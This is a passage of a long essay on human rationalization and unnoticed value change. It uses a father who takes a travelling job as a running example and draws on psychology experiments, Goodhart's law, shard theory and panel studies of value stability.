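In one of the critical commentaries published alongside the article, Ellis and Schwitzgebel objected that Cushman had described an unusual kind of rationalization and left out the ordinary kind. The newspaper customer in their example wanted to keep the $20 before she looked for reasons, and that wish distorted her search. It isn't obvious what instinct or custom she was learning from.

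They also worried that rationalization does social harm. In an honest argument, a person states the reason that keeps them convinced, so other people can change their mind by refuting it. If someone refutes the customer's complaint about the damp newspapers, she will move on to another excuse without ever discussing her real reason.

The philosopher Jason D'Cruz added that false beliefs make it harder for people to get what they want. In his example, a man hides his growing credit-card debt from his wife and tells himself that the truth would make her unbearably anxious. If he believes this, he may not see the danger to his marriage until it is too late. D'Cruz pointed out that rationalization benefits people on average only if such losses are smaller than the gains from cases like the snake, and nobody has measured either.

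Cushman replied by distinguishing two functions of rationalization. Self-serving rationalization makes a person's conduct look good. Self-benefitting rationalization, a term he took from another commentator, transfers information from instincts, habits and norms to reasoning. He accepted that people more often mean the self-serving kind when they use the word, and that people also rationalize before they act.

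This answers the complaint that Cushman had ignored the ordinary kind of rationalization, but it makes his theory much less useful for defending any particular change. The two kinds differ in function, but Cushman allows that they may share a single mechanism. If they do, the customer and the woman with the snake could go through the same mental steps and feel equally sincere, and neither could tell by introspection which kind she had engaged in.

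Other critics questioned whether there was much to explain. Several, including Stafford in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, thought Cushman had overstated what the experiments showed. Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer noted that Sharot's participants had shifted their ratings very little. They also pointed out that most of the Fijian mothers interviewed believed the forbidden seafood could harm their babies. This suggests that the mothers were following the taboo for a reason, but they may have acquired the belief by rationalizing the taboo, as the theory would predict. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to find out whether the women held the belief before they began to follow the taboo.

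Cushman replied that the effects are small because psychologists usually study acts from which there is nothing to learn. In Sharot's study, a computer allocated the holidays at random, so a sensible person who looked inward for a preference would find little and change their mind only slightly. Someone in a real travel agency who feels drawn to Greece without knowing why might learn more by trying to explain the feeling.

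That is a fair point about Sharot's experiment, but it applies less well to the political experiments in Lund. The false answers there also carried no information about anyone's opinions, yet people who accepted them changed their opinions a lot. They were not being unreasonable, since they thought the answers were theirs, but this means that people can make a sound inference from an act they never performed.

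Some direct evidence suggests that explaining one's intuitions can help. The psychologist Wim De Neys described studies of a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people must work out the price of the ball. Good reasoners often get the answer, five cents, straight away but can't justify it until they have thought for longer. Working out the explanation then improves their understanding. The puzzle is a favourable case, though, because anyone can check the answer with arithmetic, which isn't possible for a claim about values such as "family comes first".

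### Poor feedback and an audience

Someone who moves to a country that drives on the right quickly corrects a habit of driving on the left. Stephen and Jonathan Weinberg argued that many important decisions offer no such correction, including what to study, how to save for retirement and whom to marry. In their example, a worker unconsciously copies older colleagues who save little, then finds reasons for doing so. If the worker had been aware of the real influence, they might have noticed that the older colleagues have more generous pensions.

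Accepting a job that will take one away from two small children belongs on the Weinbergs' list, because few people do it often enough to get better at it. The father may also be following a norm that a good provider takes the better-paid job. That norm may have served families well when one wage had to support everyone, but he can't tell from how strongly he feels drawn to the job whether it still does.

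Cushman accepted that instincts and norms may go out of date faster than they used to, but he still thought it foolish to throw them away. A child who refused to copy anyone would have to work out for herself whether bread needs yeast, kneading or even an oven, and her first loaf would probably be worse than an obedient apprentice's. He also granted that what helps people survive and reproduce may not be morally right. By a "useful" desire he meant one that promotes biological fitness. The father's desire for status might be useful in that sense and still be bad for his children.

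Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier instead think that people rationalize mainly to protect their reputation. An explanation reassures others only if the speaker seems likely to live by it, so people who give one come under pressure to stick to it. If this is right, people should rationalize more in front of an audience and choose reasons the audience will like. In a 2000 study that Altay and Mercier cite, having to justify a choice made participants in Hong Kong more likely to pick a compromise option and Americans less likely to, in line with what each culture approves of.

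Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka similarly think that the main benefit of rationalization is that it makes people predictable, and so more attractive as partners. They add that it sometimes improves decisions by making beliefs less accurate.

These explanations suggest considering whom the father was talking to. If he first told his wife that "quality matters more than quantity" and has felt bound by it ever since, his view may be better evidence about what she would accept than about his children or himself.

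### Acting in order to think well of oneself

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole extend the idea of an audience to the person's own later self. In their 2011 model of self-signalling, people have some sense of how much they care about something when they act, but later they remember the act better than the feeling. They know this, so they choose partly based on what they will later infer about themselves from the act.

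In a simplified version with made-up numbers, half of a group of people care strongly about the library. Going to the meeting is worth 3 to those who care and 1 to those who don't, but it takes time and effort that everyone values at 4. Everyone also likes to believe that they care, and being certain of it is worth 2. Staying at home is worth 0.

If only people who care go to the meeting, everyone can later infer correctly from their own attendance whether they cared. The meeting itself is worth 3 to someone who cares and 1 to someone who doesn't, the effort of going subtracts 4, and being able to see oneself as someone who cares adds 2. Going is therefore worth 3 − 4 + 2 = 1 to someone who cares, so they go, and 1 − 4 + 2 = −1 to someone who doesn't, so they stay at home. People who care go only because they don't want to see themselves as someone who would skip it, since the meeting itself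 isn't worth the effort to them.

If certainty is now worth 4, someone who doesn't care could get 1 − 4 + 4 = 1 by going, so some of them will. As more of them go, attendance becomes weaker evidence of caring. Their share stops rising when a third of those who don't care attend. Only 75% of the people at the meeting then care, so going is worth 1 − 4 + (4 × 0.75) = 0 to someone who doesn't, the same as staying at home.

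The more people want a good opinion of themselves, the less they can learn about their values from their good deeds. In Bayesian terms, the wish to feel committed weakens the evidence as the storm does, except that it makes people more likely to go to the meeting. It is also easier to overlook than a storm, because people who admit that they went to feel good about themselves feel less good about having gone. The dictators who didn't click the button may also have been managing the evidence about their own values.

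Self-signalling can also preserve a value. If the father had seen the job offer as a test of what kind of father he was, he might have refused it.

### Preferences made on the spot

All of this assumes that the woman cares about the library to some definite degree, and that her behaviour can reveal how much. Some psychologists think people often have no such preference until somebody asks, and then put one together from whatever comes to mind.

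In a classic 1971 study, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a very good chance of winning a little and the other with a modest chance of winning a lot. People often chose the safer bet, then put a higher price on the riskier one. Of 173 participants in one experiment, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. People seem to focus more on the odds when choosing and more on the prize when naming a price, so it is hard to say which bet they "really" preferred.

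If preferences arise in this way, a person can give a new answer without abandoning a value they already held. This would explain choice blindness well. Perhaps many of the participants in Lund had no settled view on homework help and formed one each time from whatever information they had at hand.

But people don't make up their preferences entirely from nothing. In a 2003 study, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had students write down the last two digits of their social security number before bidding on goods such as wine and keyboards. Students with higher numbers tended to bid more, although later researchers often found a much weaker effect. Yet even with an arbitrary starting point, the students generally offered more for the better of two bottles, so their ranking wasn't arbitrary.

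Values concern how a person ranks things, so the father can't easily claim that he had no ranking before the job offer. If he turned down evening work for years to be home for dinner, he already put his family above his career. But he may never have had to decide how much time with them he would give up for this much money. When the offer came, he could decide that for the first time without abandoning any of his values, though he would be wrong to say that he had always held that view.

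### The fox and the Stoic

In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe people who stop wanting what they can't have. He contrasted this with deliberate character planning, in which people set out to change their own desires. A Stoic who trains himself not to want wealth may end up with the same desires as a poor man who stopped wanting it because he couldn't have it. According to Elster, the difference is that the Stoic chose the change, whereas frustration caused it in the poor man without his noticing.

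Elster also distinguished both from learning. Someone who moves from the country to the city and finds that they like it has learned something, and should still like the city after moving back. If they go back to preferring the country as soon as they return, their taste was probably just following their circumstances. The father could check his own view in the same way by imagining that his company ended all travel tomorrow. If he thinks he would soon go back to saying that children need their parents around, his view depends on his job.

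Luc Bovens, who criticised Elster's account in 1992, distinguished character planning from sour grapes by how well a new preference fits with everything else the person values. Someone who plans their character changes their reasons as well as their desires. The Stoic no longer admires rich people or envies their houses, so his indifference to money fits his other attitudes. The sour-grapes fox no longer wants these grapes, but it still has all its old reasons to want them, since it still likes sweet fruit and would still be impressed by a fox that could jump higher.

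An advantage of Bovens's approach is that people don't have to trace how a desire developed. People who have slowly come to love a stepchild may be unable to say how it happened, and nobody should hold that against them.

The weakness of checking an inferred value against a person's other attitudes is that the person can later bring those attitudes into line with it. The newspaper customer who excused herself went on to excuse Julio for the sake of consistency. A year into the job, the father may sincerely think that his travelling neighbour is a good parent too. An unnoticed revision looks more coherent the further it spreads, so the fit between a person's attitudes is most informative soon after the change.

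### Three tests for the father

Bem's and Cushman's arguments suggest judging a revision of one's values by whether the act carried any information. The storm example shows that the person must also consider the pressures they acted under. Elster's distinction adds the question of whether the person could know how the change came about.

| Case | Did the act carry information? | Did the person count the pressures? | Could they know how the change came about? |
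|---|---|---|---|
| She skips a meeting on a fine evening and doubts her commitment | Yes | There were none to count | Yes |
| She skips it in a storm and doubts her commitment | No | No | Yes, if she recalls the storm |
| Someone comes to prefer a face after a secret switch | No | No | Only if told of the switch |
| A Stoic trains himself to want less money | Not needed | Yes | Yes |

The first two tests are for judging inferences, so they suit someone trying to find out what they value but have little bearing on the Stoic, who isn't inferring anything from his conduct. Only the third test applies to him, and it is too weak to use alone. Cusimano and Lombrozo's participants recognised the bias in their moral beliefs and approved of it, which shows that people can know how they reached a conclusion and still have poor grounds for it.

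The father's decision did carry some information. Suppose that he was 80% sure that his family came first. He thinks a man like that would take such a job 30% of the time, and a man who puts his career first would take it 80% of the time. After accepting, he should be

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.60

or 60% sure. If he had a heavy mortgage, the figures might be 70% and 90%, and he should still be 76% sure.

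Allowing for outside pressures when inferring values from actions gives people room to deceive themselves. A man who took a better-paid job at his family's expense may find it comfortable to believe "I had to pay the mortgage." But the mortgage excuses his choice only to the extent that it would have swayed a man who put his family first. If the family could have managed on his old salary, the pressure was weak.

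Either way, the most he can infer from the decision is that he may care more about his career than he had realised. That would be uncomfortable, and he could discuss it with his wife. Instead, he has concluded that hours at home matter less than he used to think. Accepting the job gave him no evidence for that, since the company made its offer without knowing anything about what his children need. He might have got some if he had watched how they coped over the following year.

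He also fails the third test for now, because he thinks "I always thought so" and sees no change to explain. He could still pass it if his sister reminded him of what he used to say or he found an old diary. He would then have to decide whether he wanted to keep his new priorities, as the Stoic did before he began.

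## Whether rationalization is a case of Goodhart's law

The father wanted to do right by his family, and a year later he feels that he has. If he got that feeling by collecting reasons until he had enough, it is a poor guide to whether he did right. This is similar to the problem that schools have with exam scores and companies have with sales targets, which is usually called Goodhart's law.

In a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for the purpose of control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

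Let V be the target, what a person wants, and let U be a proxy that is easier to observe and usually goes along with V. A head teacher wants pupils to learn (V), so she looks at their exam scores (U). If she starts to reward teachers for high scores, they drill their pupils in old exam papers. The scores rise but become a poorer guide to what the pupils have learned. V need not fall, and may even keep rising, but more slowly than U.

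### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball coach who picks players by height. Such a coach could run into all four.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy U is the target V plus noise. If a coach recruits players by height, they will tend to be better than average, but by less than their height would lead you to expect, because the coach has also selected for the part of height unrelated to skill. Manheim and Garrabrant think this is unavoidable with any inexact proxy.

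In extremal Goodhart, the search leads to cases unlike those where the proxy worked. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 8 feet 11 inches tall and needed leg braces to walk.

In causal Goodhart, someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the target. If the coach buys thick-soled shoes, the players measure taller but don't play any better.

In adversarial Goodhart, other people with their own goals exploit the proxy. Players who want a place on the team lie about their height.

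### Failure without a cheat

Unlike the lying players, most people who rationalize don't know what they are doing. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue that proxies can fail even when nobody intends to cheat.

John and colleagues begin with a case in which people did cheat. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi paid a reward for dead rats, and later for rat tails alone. Residents began to breed rats for their tails, and rats without tails appeared around the city. In the paper's terms, the government was the regulator, the part of a system that pursues a goal by giving feedback, and its goal was fewer rats. The agents were the residents who responded to the reward, and the proxy was the number of tails they brought in.

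The agents need not be people, or even conscious. In John and colleagues' account of addiction, the goal is the person's wellbeing, and the proxy is a dopamine signal that the brain uses to estimate how valuable things are. The agents are neural representations of possible actions, which compete for attention and time. A drug raises the signal directly, so the brain comes to overvalue taking it, without any part of the brain trying to trick another.

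John and colleagues think that a proxy comes under pressure whenever agents gain or lose according to it and there are many ways to raise it that are partly independent of the goal. The proxy won't necessarily fail, because something else may hold the pressure in check. For example, a company with badly chosen sales targets may change them when its profits fall.

Rationalization might fit this scheme in three ways.

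| What the person does | Goal | Proxy | What competes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for a reason | Being justified | Feeling justified | Possible reasons |
| Protects a self-image | Acting well | Seeing oneself as consistent | Possible descriptions of the act |
| Rewrites the value | An earlier or idealized value | The present value | Possible rankings of values |

### The best of ten bad reasons

How convincing a reason feels is normally some guide to how good it is. But suppose the father thinks of ten justifications for taking the job, all of them worthless. His impression of each is off by a random amount from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), so he overrates some and underrates others but is right on average.

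He won't rely on the average reason, though. He will rely on the one that seems best. For n reasons, the expected apparent merit of the best one is

∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ is the chance that a single impression falls below x. With ten reasons, this comes to 1.54, so the best reason will look about one and a half standard deviations better than it is. With a hundred reasons, it will look 2.51 standard deviations better. He can be an unbiased judge of every single reason and still end up with a flattering impression of the one he uses.

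This assumes that his errors are independent. If the ten reasons are versions of the same excuse, choosing the best of them adds little error. If his errors are independent but he also wants the job so much that he overrates every reason by one standard deviation, the best of ten will look 2.54 standard deviations better than it is.

People probably don't go through a fixed number of reasons. If Kunda is right that they look for a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, they can stop when they have one that seems good enough. Manheim and Garrabrant describe selection in a similar way, as a threshold that the proxy must reach. Suppose the father is strict and accepts only a reason that looks at least 2 standard deviations good. A worthless reason will pass about 2.3% of the time. The chance that at least one passes is

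1 − 0.977¹⁰ = 0.21

for ten reasons, and 0.90 for a hundred. A high standard protects him only if he is willing to give up the search.

Some reasons are better than others. If their real merit varies as much as the father's errors do, the best-looking of ten will seem 2.18 standard deviations better than average, in the same units, but will really be 1.09 better. Half of its apparent merit is real, so the search has found him a fairly good argument. *Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional Goodhart looks like the easiest kind to beat, since one can "just use Bayes". In this case the father should halve his first impression, but if all his reasons are worthless, he should cut it to zero. To choose the right correction, he has to know how reliable his impressions are, and he is not in a good position to judge that because he badly wants the job.

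The strength of Goodhart's law also depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that normally distributed errors produce only a very weak form of the law. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in real merit, higher scores go with lower merit among the top-scoring options. People's errors about reasons could be like this if they usually judge sensibly but occasionally get completely carried away by an idea.

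The father could ask his sister what she thinks of his best reason. If her errors are independent of his, she will on average rate a worthless reason at zero, no matter how many reasons he considered before choosing it. But he can easily spoil this check by asking ten people and remembering only the most encouraging answer.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that regressional failure doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about, and that any definition that includes it is very broad. On a narrower definition, the best-of-ten calculation would just be an example of selection producing overestimates.

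But the father also makes himself feel more justified without improving his reasons. He stops reading about child development before he reaches the criticism, much as the dictators in the wiggle-room experiments avoided the button. This is causal Goodhart, like the thick-soled shoes. A recruiter who has learned what fathers like to hear could add adversarial Goodhart by telling him how proud his children will be.

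One could also doubt that rationalizers have a target. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect in terms of a goal that the optimizer intends. The newspaper customer wanted $20, and it isn't obvious that she wanted to know whether keeping it was right. If she would have kept it anyway, her excuses didn't fail as a proxy, because she wasn't using them to find anything out. But if she would have returned it had she found no respectable excuse, she wanted both to keep the money and to avoid doing wrong. She used the feeling of being justified to check that she wasn't doing wrong, while her wish for the money influenced which thoughts she checked. Goodhart's law fits that case, and the optimization pressure would come from Byrnes's mechanism, in which a pleasant ending keeps a line of thought going.

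### A good opinion of oneself

People who keep their promises tend to see themselves as reliable, so a person's self-image is usually some evidence of how they act. The father can improve his self-image by coming home when he said he would, which also makes him a better father. He can also decide that a phone call from the airport counts as being there, which improves only his self-image. If he admits to his daughter that he broke a promise and makes it up to her, he acts better but may think less of himself for a while. If he uses how he feels about himself as his guide, he will make excuses more often and apologize less.

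Batson's coin experiment shows a gap of this kind, because flipping the coin improved people's opinion of what they had done without making the result fairer.

Consistency is an especially weak proxy for acting well because people can become more consistent by lowering their standards. For example, the customer who excused Julio for keeping extra change was consistent.

Bénabou and Tirole's model of self-signalling also fits Goodhart's law. Once people went to the library meeting partly for what going would show about them, attendance became a poorer proxy for caring about the library.

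There are two reasons to be cautious about this account. First, it needs something to drive people towards consistency, and the evidence that the discomfort of dissonance does so is weak. Second, some people, perhaps including many of the generous dictators, may want the self-image for its own sake. If they feel generous, they have what they wanted, so Goodhart's law doesn't apply to them. It does apply to people who want to be fair and mistake feeling fair for being fair.

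### When the target moves

If the father has revised his values, he may now be judging the job against a different target. Suppose his old job scored 8 for family and 3 for career, and the travelling job scores 4 and 9. He gave family 70% of the weight before the offer, and a year later he gives it 40%.

| | Old job | Travelling job |
|---|---|---|
| Family 70%, career 30% | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Family 40%, career 60% | 5.0 | 7.0 |

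Taking the job lost him a point by his earlier weights but gained him two by his present ones. Goodhart's law is about the gap between a proxy and a target, so whether anything has failed here depends on which weights count as the target.

John and colleagues accept that every claim of proxy failure depends on a particular goal. They give the example of the artificial sweetener aspartame, which activates the receptors that evolved to detect sugar. If the goal is to find food rich in energy, sweetness has failed as a proxy. But people who choose sweeteners want the taste without the calories, and aspartame gives them that. In *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, a commentary on the article, Pernu (2024) similarly argues that whether a proxy fails depends on how wide a view of the system one takes.

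One can even define values so that the failure is impossible. John and colleagues cite the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, who argued in 1988 that an addict's drug-taking reflects the addict's preferences. By the same reasoning, the father's values are whatever his present choices reveal, so he can't have betrayed them. Anyone who thinks he has must judge his choices by some other standard.

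His earlier ranking is one possibility. If he wrote it down, a researcher can measure how far he has moved from it. But people also learn, so it would be strange to count every change of mind since the age of thirty as a failure.

Another possibility is an idealized ranking, the one he would reach with full information and time to reflect. This allows for learning, but nobody can observe such a ranking, and there may be more than one. *Goodhart*, an essay about inferring what people want, argues that several accounts of a person's wishes can fit the same brain without being competing guesses at a single truth. This goes further than the psychologists who think people construct many preferences on the spot, since even complete knowledge of the brain would not settle what the person wants. The new ranking might then be a failure by one reasonable idealization and an improvement by another.

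The difficulty is smaller if the father has revised only a proxy for something else he values. He may have cared about being home for dinner because he thought it was good for the children. Their welfare is then the fixed target, and hours at home and "quality time" are two proxies for it. Replacing a poor proxy with a better one would be sensible.

The danger is that he chooses the proxy on which he scores best. Suppose he is an exactly average father with five independent measures of fatherhood to choose from, and his scores vary by chance around the average. If he picks the measure on which he scores highest, he should expect it to place him 1.16 standard deviations above average. Real measures would overlap, so the gain would be smaller. But his score would still improve only because he chose the measure, and his children would be no better off.

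### Values that steer the search

So far, we have treated the father's values as something like a test that his reasons have to pass. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, thinks this is generally the wrong picture of how values work. He and Quintin Pope developed shard theory, which explains values as the result of learning from reward. When an action is rewarding, the brain strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it, making them more likely in similar situations. Over many such events, the person acquires many influences on their decisions, each active in certain contexts. Turner calls these influences shards.

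A person who values sweets might have one influence that makes them reach for sweets they see, another that makes them plan a trip to the shop when hungry, and another that makes their mouth water when they hear the word. On Turner's account, having these influences is enough to value sweets. If the person lost the last of these influences, they would still value sweets in the ordinary sense.

Turner uses this account to argue that values don't have to be foolproof.

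His first premise is that a value affects which plans a person thinks of and chooses, but is not a score that the person tries to maximize. For example, someone who likes sweets looks for sweets, rather than for whatever experience would most strongly activate that liking.

The second is that a standard has to be foolproof only if someone is searching for whatever it rates most highly. Turner imagines a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. If she made the child care about what she would judge to be hard work, a clever enough child would look for ways to impress her and could exploit any flaw in her judgement. If she instead made the child care about working hard, the child would have no reason to look for those flaws.

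So imperfect values can still lead to good results. For example, one student might care a little more about grades and spend more time on exam technique, and another might care more about learning and forget a quiz while reading about physics. Both value school and will probably do well.

The last premise is that people who can think about their own thinking avoid what would fool them. They can often predict that a line of thought will mislead them, which gives them a reason not to start on it, since they would get less of what they value. Turner describes a kind man who turns abusive in one particular holiday home. If he knows this about himself, he will stay away.

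Turner admits that ordinary overestimates still happen. Someone choosing between three research projects may pick the wrong one because they were in a bad mood when they considered a better one. But in the calculation above, the expected overestimate with three options is only 0.85 standard deviations, and the person isn't trying to make it larger.

One critic pointed out that considering only two or three plans is not much protection, because it also matters where those plans came from. This is a serious problem with rationalization, since if the father's wish for the job decides which three thoughts occur to him, those three are enough for him to rationalize. The same critic imagined a child who has learned to value something close to hard work, such as doing difficult things, and who enrols in harder and harder courses while their grades get worse. A value that is slightly off can do harm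 without anyone being deceived. Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect, though they probably have to be pretty good.

### Alice goes to church

Turner also has an account of how people rationalize their way into new values. Alice, an atheist, is dating Rick, who is religious.

1. Being with Rick is rewarding, so Alice acquires influences that favour whatever makes him happy and makes him like her more.
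2. These influences draw on her knowledge of the world to find plans that would have this effect. One such plan is to convert.
3. If she considered that plan openly, she would reject it, because her other values oppose changing her beliefs to please a boyfriend.
4. She therefore becomes aware only of reasons to go to Rick's church that her other values can accept. It would be respectful, church is interesting, she would see more of Rick, and she can always leave if she feels her views shifting.
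5. She goes, and the experience is rewarding.
6. The reward strengthens her churchgoing and the thoughts that go with it, until religion has become one of her values.
7. She converts, and Rick is happier and likes her more.

Turner calls the sixth step value drift, which he defines as a substantial change, caused by reward, in the balance of power among the influences active in everyday life. The revision would be only partly unnoticed, since Alice could hardly fail to notice that she had joined a church, though she might not know that she had joined to please Rick.

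In this account, what a person is thinking when the reward arrives matters a good deal, because the brain can only strengthen thoughts it has had. So when a friend praises Turner's work, he turns his attention to the careful thinking behind it, so that he will want to think carefully rather than to be popular. He admits this is a hunch, but if he is right, a rationalization could sometimes protect a value. If the father thinks of his children's security whenever his boss praises him, the praise might strengthen his concern for them as well as his ambition.

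### Are the two accounts consistent?

Turner's argument and his story about Alice seem to conflict. He argues that people don't generally search for ways round their own values, but in step 4 Alice's wish to please Rick leads to such a search. It selects reasons for going to church that her other values fail to oppose. The plan would have failed if those values had opposed churchgoing as a step towards conversion, so it depended on their not being foolproof.

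The two can be reconciled if the last premise of Turner's argument applies to each value separately. Alice's atheism gives her a reason to avoid thoughts that would trick her into religion. Her wish to please Rick gives her a reason to avoid mistakes about what pleases him, but no reason to protect her atheism. Turner's argument explains why a person with a single value wouldn't fool themselves. But under his theory everyone has many values, and a person with several may still use one to get around another.

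Turner could add that Alice isn't reflective enough. If she knew how people talk themselves into things, she could ask where a year of Sundays with Rick was likely to lead. He thinks people can learn to rationalize less, but most people who rationalize haven't yet learned to.

In terms of Goodhart's law, Alice's goal is to keep her own convictions, and her proxy is whether a plan feels like a threat to them. Her wish to please Rick makes a plan feel less threatening than it is, much as a basketball player who lies about his height seems taller than he is.

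### Who is hiding what from whom?

A reader of Turner's account objected that the influences in Alice's mind are all informed by the same knowledge of the world. If the prediction that church leads to conversion can inform her wish to please Rick, it can also inform her atheism, which should then count against churchgoing as heavily as against converting. The reader suggested that the one deceived might instead be Alice's conscious self.

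Turner replied that some planning is probably unconscious, and that a prediction made during it may not be available to every influence. The whole explanation depends on this possibility, but he gives no independent evidence for it. He had already said that he was confused about how the plan could stay hidden, and that he thought it was only partly hidden.

A second objection is that Alice needs no hidden plan. In another commenter's version, she has only scattered thoughts, some of which meet more resistance than others. The idea of converting puts her off, and she has mixed feelings about going to church with Rick. But she likes the thought of sitting close to him there and of how pleased he would be. She can also imagine disagreeing with the sermon, which fits her view of herself. The thoughts that meet little resistance survive and combine until she has decided to go. After that, reward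 leads her to the same outcome, although no part of her mind was aiming at it.

Turner summarized this as repeatedly filtering and refining a crude idea, and said it didn't sound quite right to him, for reasons he wanted to think about further. The simpler version seems more plausible. It avoids the problem of shared knowledge, because nothing has to be kept secret, and it requires only Byrnes's observation that people pursue pleasant thoughts and drop unpleasant ones.

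It also doesn't free Alice from Goodhart's law. If she drops every thought that feels like a threat to her convictions, the thoughts that remain will include harmless ones and ones whose danger she has failed to notice. The more of them she considers, the more likely she is to find a dangerous one that she likes. As John and colleagues argue, selection is enough to make a proxy fail, even if nobody intends it to.

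### Putting a value into words

The third objection is to Turner's first premise. People act on their values, but they also notice what they tend to do, work out what it is for, and pursue that purpose deliberately.

The commenter who made this objection imagined the hard-working child having to spend a pandemic on a tropical island, with recorded lessons and a grandmother who keeps baking cakes. None of the child's school habits fit there, but a child who has realised "I value working hard" can look out for new distractions and plan around them. Similarly, someone who knows they hate spiders will think to check for them before agreeing to spend a night in a haunted house, while someone with only a learned aversion may agree because spiders never cross their mind.

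The commenter argued that Goodhart's law applies again here. The sentence "I value working hard" summarizes many separate habits and feelings, and a person can pursue the summary far beyond the situations it came from. For example, a kind person might learn not to hurt people, to cheer them up and to be a good friend, then decide that all this amounts to maximizing happiness, and do something terrible for the greater good.

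A defender of shard theory replied that existing influences lead a person to adopt an explicit goal and keep it in mind, so the person has not escaped them. Those influences would also tend to steer the person away from any ideology that threatened to replace them. The defender doubted that many children who learn not to kill and to be good friends abandon these values when they become reflective adults. People who announce a grand theory often still make nearly all their decisions as they did before.

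The reply is probably right about how often people's own summaries change their values, but it doesn't show that the summaries are harmless. The father told his wife that he took the job for the family's security. Security was part of what he wanted for them, along with bedtimes and Saturdays at the lake. If he now judges each new offer by security, he is using a proxy that he chose himself for everything he wanted. He will then keep accepting better-paid jobs for as long as companies offer them, and each will take him further from the bedtimes and Saturdays.

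### Which parts fit

Goodhart's law fits rationalization best when a person sincerely wants to do right, uses a feeling or a phrase to check whether they are, and has a motive to pass the check. The father's search for reasons and his talk of security meet this description, as do Alice's thoughts about church. Self-image does too, for people who would care if theirs were false.

A rewritten value fits Goodhart's law only if one names the earlier or idealized value it departs from. We can't use the law to show that the older value was right, so we can't use it to decide whether the father should go back to that value.

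Goodhart's law isn't needed to explain other parts of the process. As far as anyone can tell, people in the choice-blindness experiments weren't searching for the most flattering explanation of their supposed choices. When the father says "I always thought so", he may just be reconstructing his past from his present opinions. That reconstruction would keep him from noticing a change, and it doesn't require a proxy to fail.

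## Whether small revisions add up to lasting change in values

Since making the large decision to take the job, the father has made many small ones. He missed a school play, then a birthday breakfast, and found a reason each time. If each reason slightly lowers the weight he gives his family, the changes could add up to what Turner calls value drift. But each change might also reverse by the following weekend.

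### A model of drift

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates what the outcome depends on. Let v be the importance the father gives to time with his family, on a ten-point scale. Pressure from work makes each act fall p points short of v. When he explains the act to himself, v moves a fraction α of the way towards the act's level, so each act lowers v by αp. With α = 0.1 and p = 1, twenty acts lower v by 2 points, for example from 8 to 6.

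Now suppose that something also pulls v back towards its starting point, by a fraction k of the gap each time. If d is the gap, then

new d = d + αp − kd

The gap stops growing when the pull, kd, equals the push, αp. At that point d = αp/k, which is 0.5 points if k = 0.2. He would slip from 8 to 7.5 and stay there, even if he kept missing school plays.

| Pull back (k) | Fall after 5 acts | After 20 acts | After 50 acts | Limit |
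|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 2.00 | 5.00 | None |
| 0.02 | 0.48 | 1.66 | 3.18 | 5.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After five acts, a weak tendency to return to one's original values looks almost the same as no such tendency. An hour-long experiment can therefore show that people's values shift, but not where the shift would stop.

The model also assumes that the pressure keeps increasing, so that each act falls a full point short of his value even after that value has dropped. If the job never requires him to act as if his value were below 7, it can fall only to 7. It would fall further only if the job demanded more, such as after a promotion that kept him away more nights. The pressure must also stay in the same direction. Twenty changes of 0.1, each randomly up or down, would typically leave him less than half a point from where he began.

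### Twelve years of answers

If small changes in people's values kept adding up, their answers to the same questionnaire should resemble their first answers less and less over the years. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) reports on 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, who were surveyed seven times from 2008 to 2020. The researchers combined ratings of 36 items into nine values close to Schwartz's and calculated, for each value, how well people kept their places relative to one another. A score of 1 means that everyone kept their place, and 0 means that the old order does not help predict the new one. The average score was 0.53 between neighbouring surveys, one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the full twelve years.

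A figure of 0.53 looks low for something that is supposed to last. But nearly all of the loss had happened by the next survey, and ten more years added little. If the answers were exact and each period's changes simply piled on top of the last, six intervals at 0.53 would leave a correlation of roughly

0.53⁶ = 0.02

The observed figure of 0.44 suggests that much of the difference between any two surveys comes from passing moods or hasty answers, while people's underlying level mostly stays the same. In the model, this corresponds to either a fairly strong pull back to that level or pushes that largely cancel out.

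These correlations would miss a decline that everyone shared, because people's ranks would stay the same. The averages did change, but not in the father's direction. Achievement stayed level in every generation, and benevolence rose slightly among the youngest. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German panels covering 18 and 26 years and found more change than most theorists expect. All the broad kinds of value changed until about age 40. As people got older, they cared more about others and less about their own success and power.

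Averages can hide changes in individuals. Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of the nine values in 2008 and 2020. The median correlation was 0.70, but for a quarter of people it was 0.47 or lower, and one person's ranking had almost reversed. Even the median overstates stability, because most people rank benevolence high and power low, so two strangers' rankings would agree to some extent. The sample also included only the 24% of the original panel who had answered every time, and their values may be more stable than those of the rest.

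The panel studies make it unlikely that most people's values drift steadily, but a minority's values could still change a great deal. The studies don't show whether these people's own compromises caused the change, or whether the people noticed it.

### A small request, then a larger one

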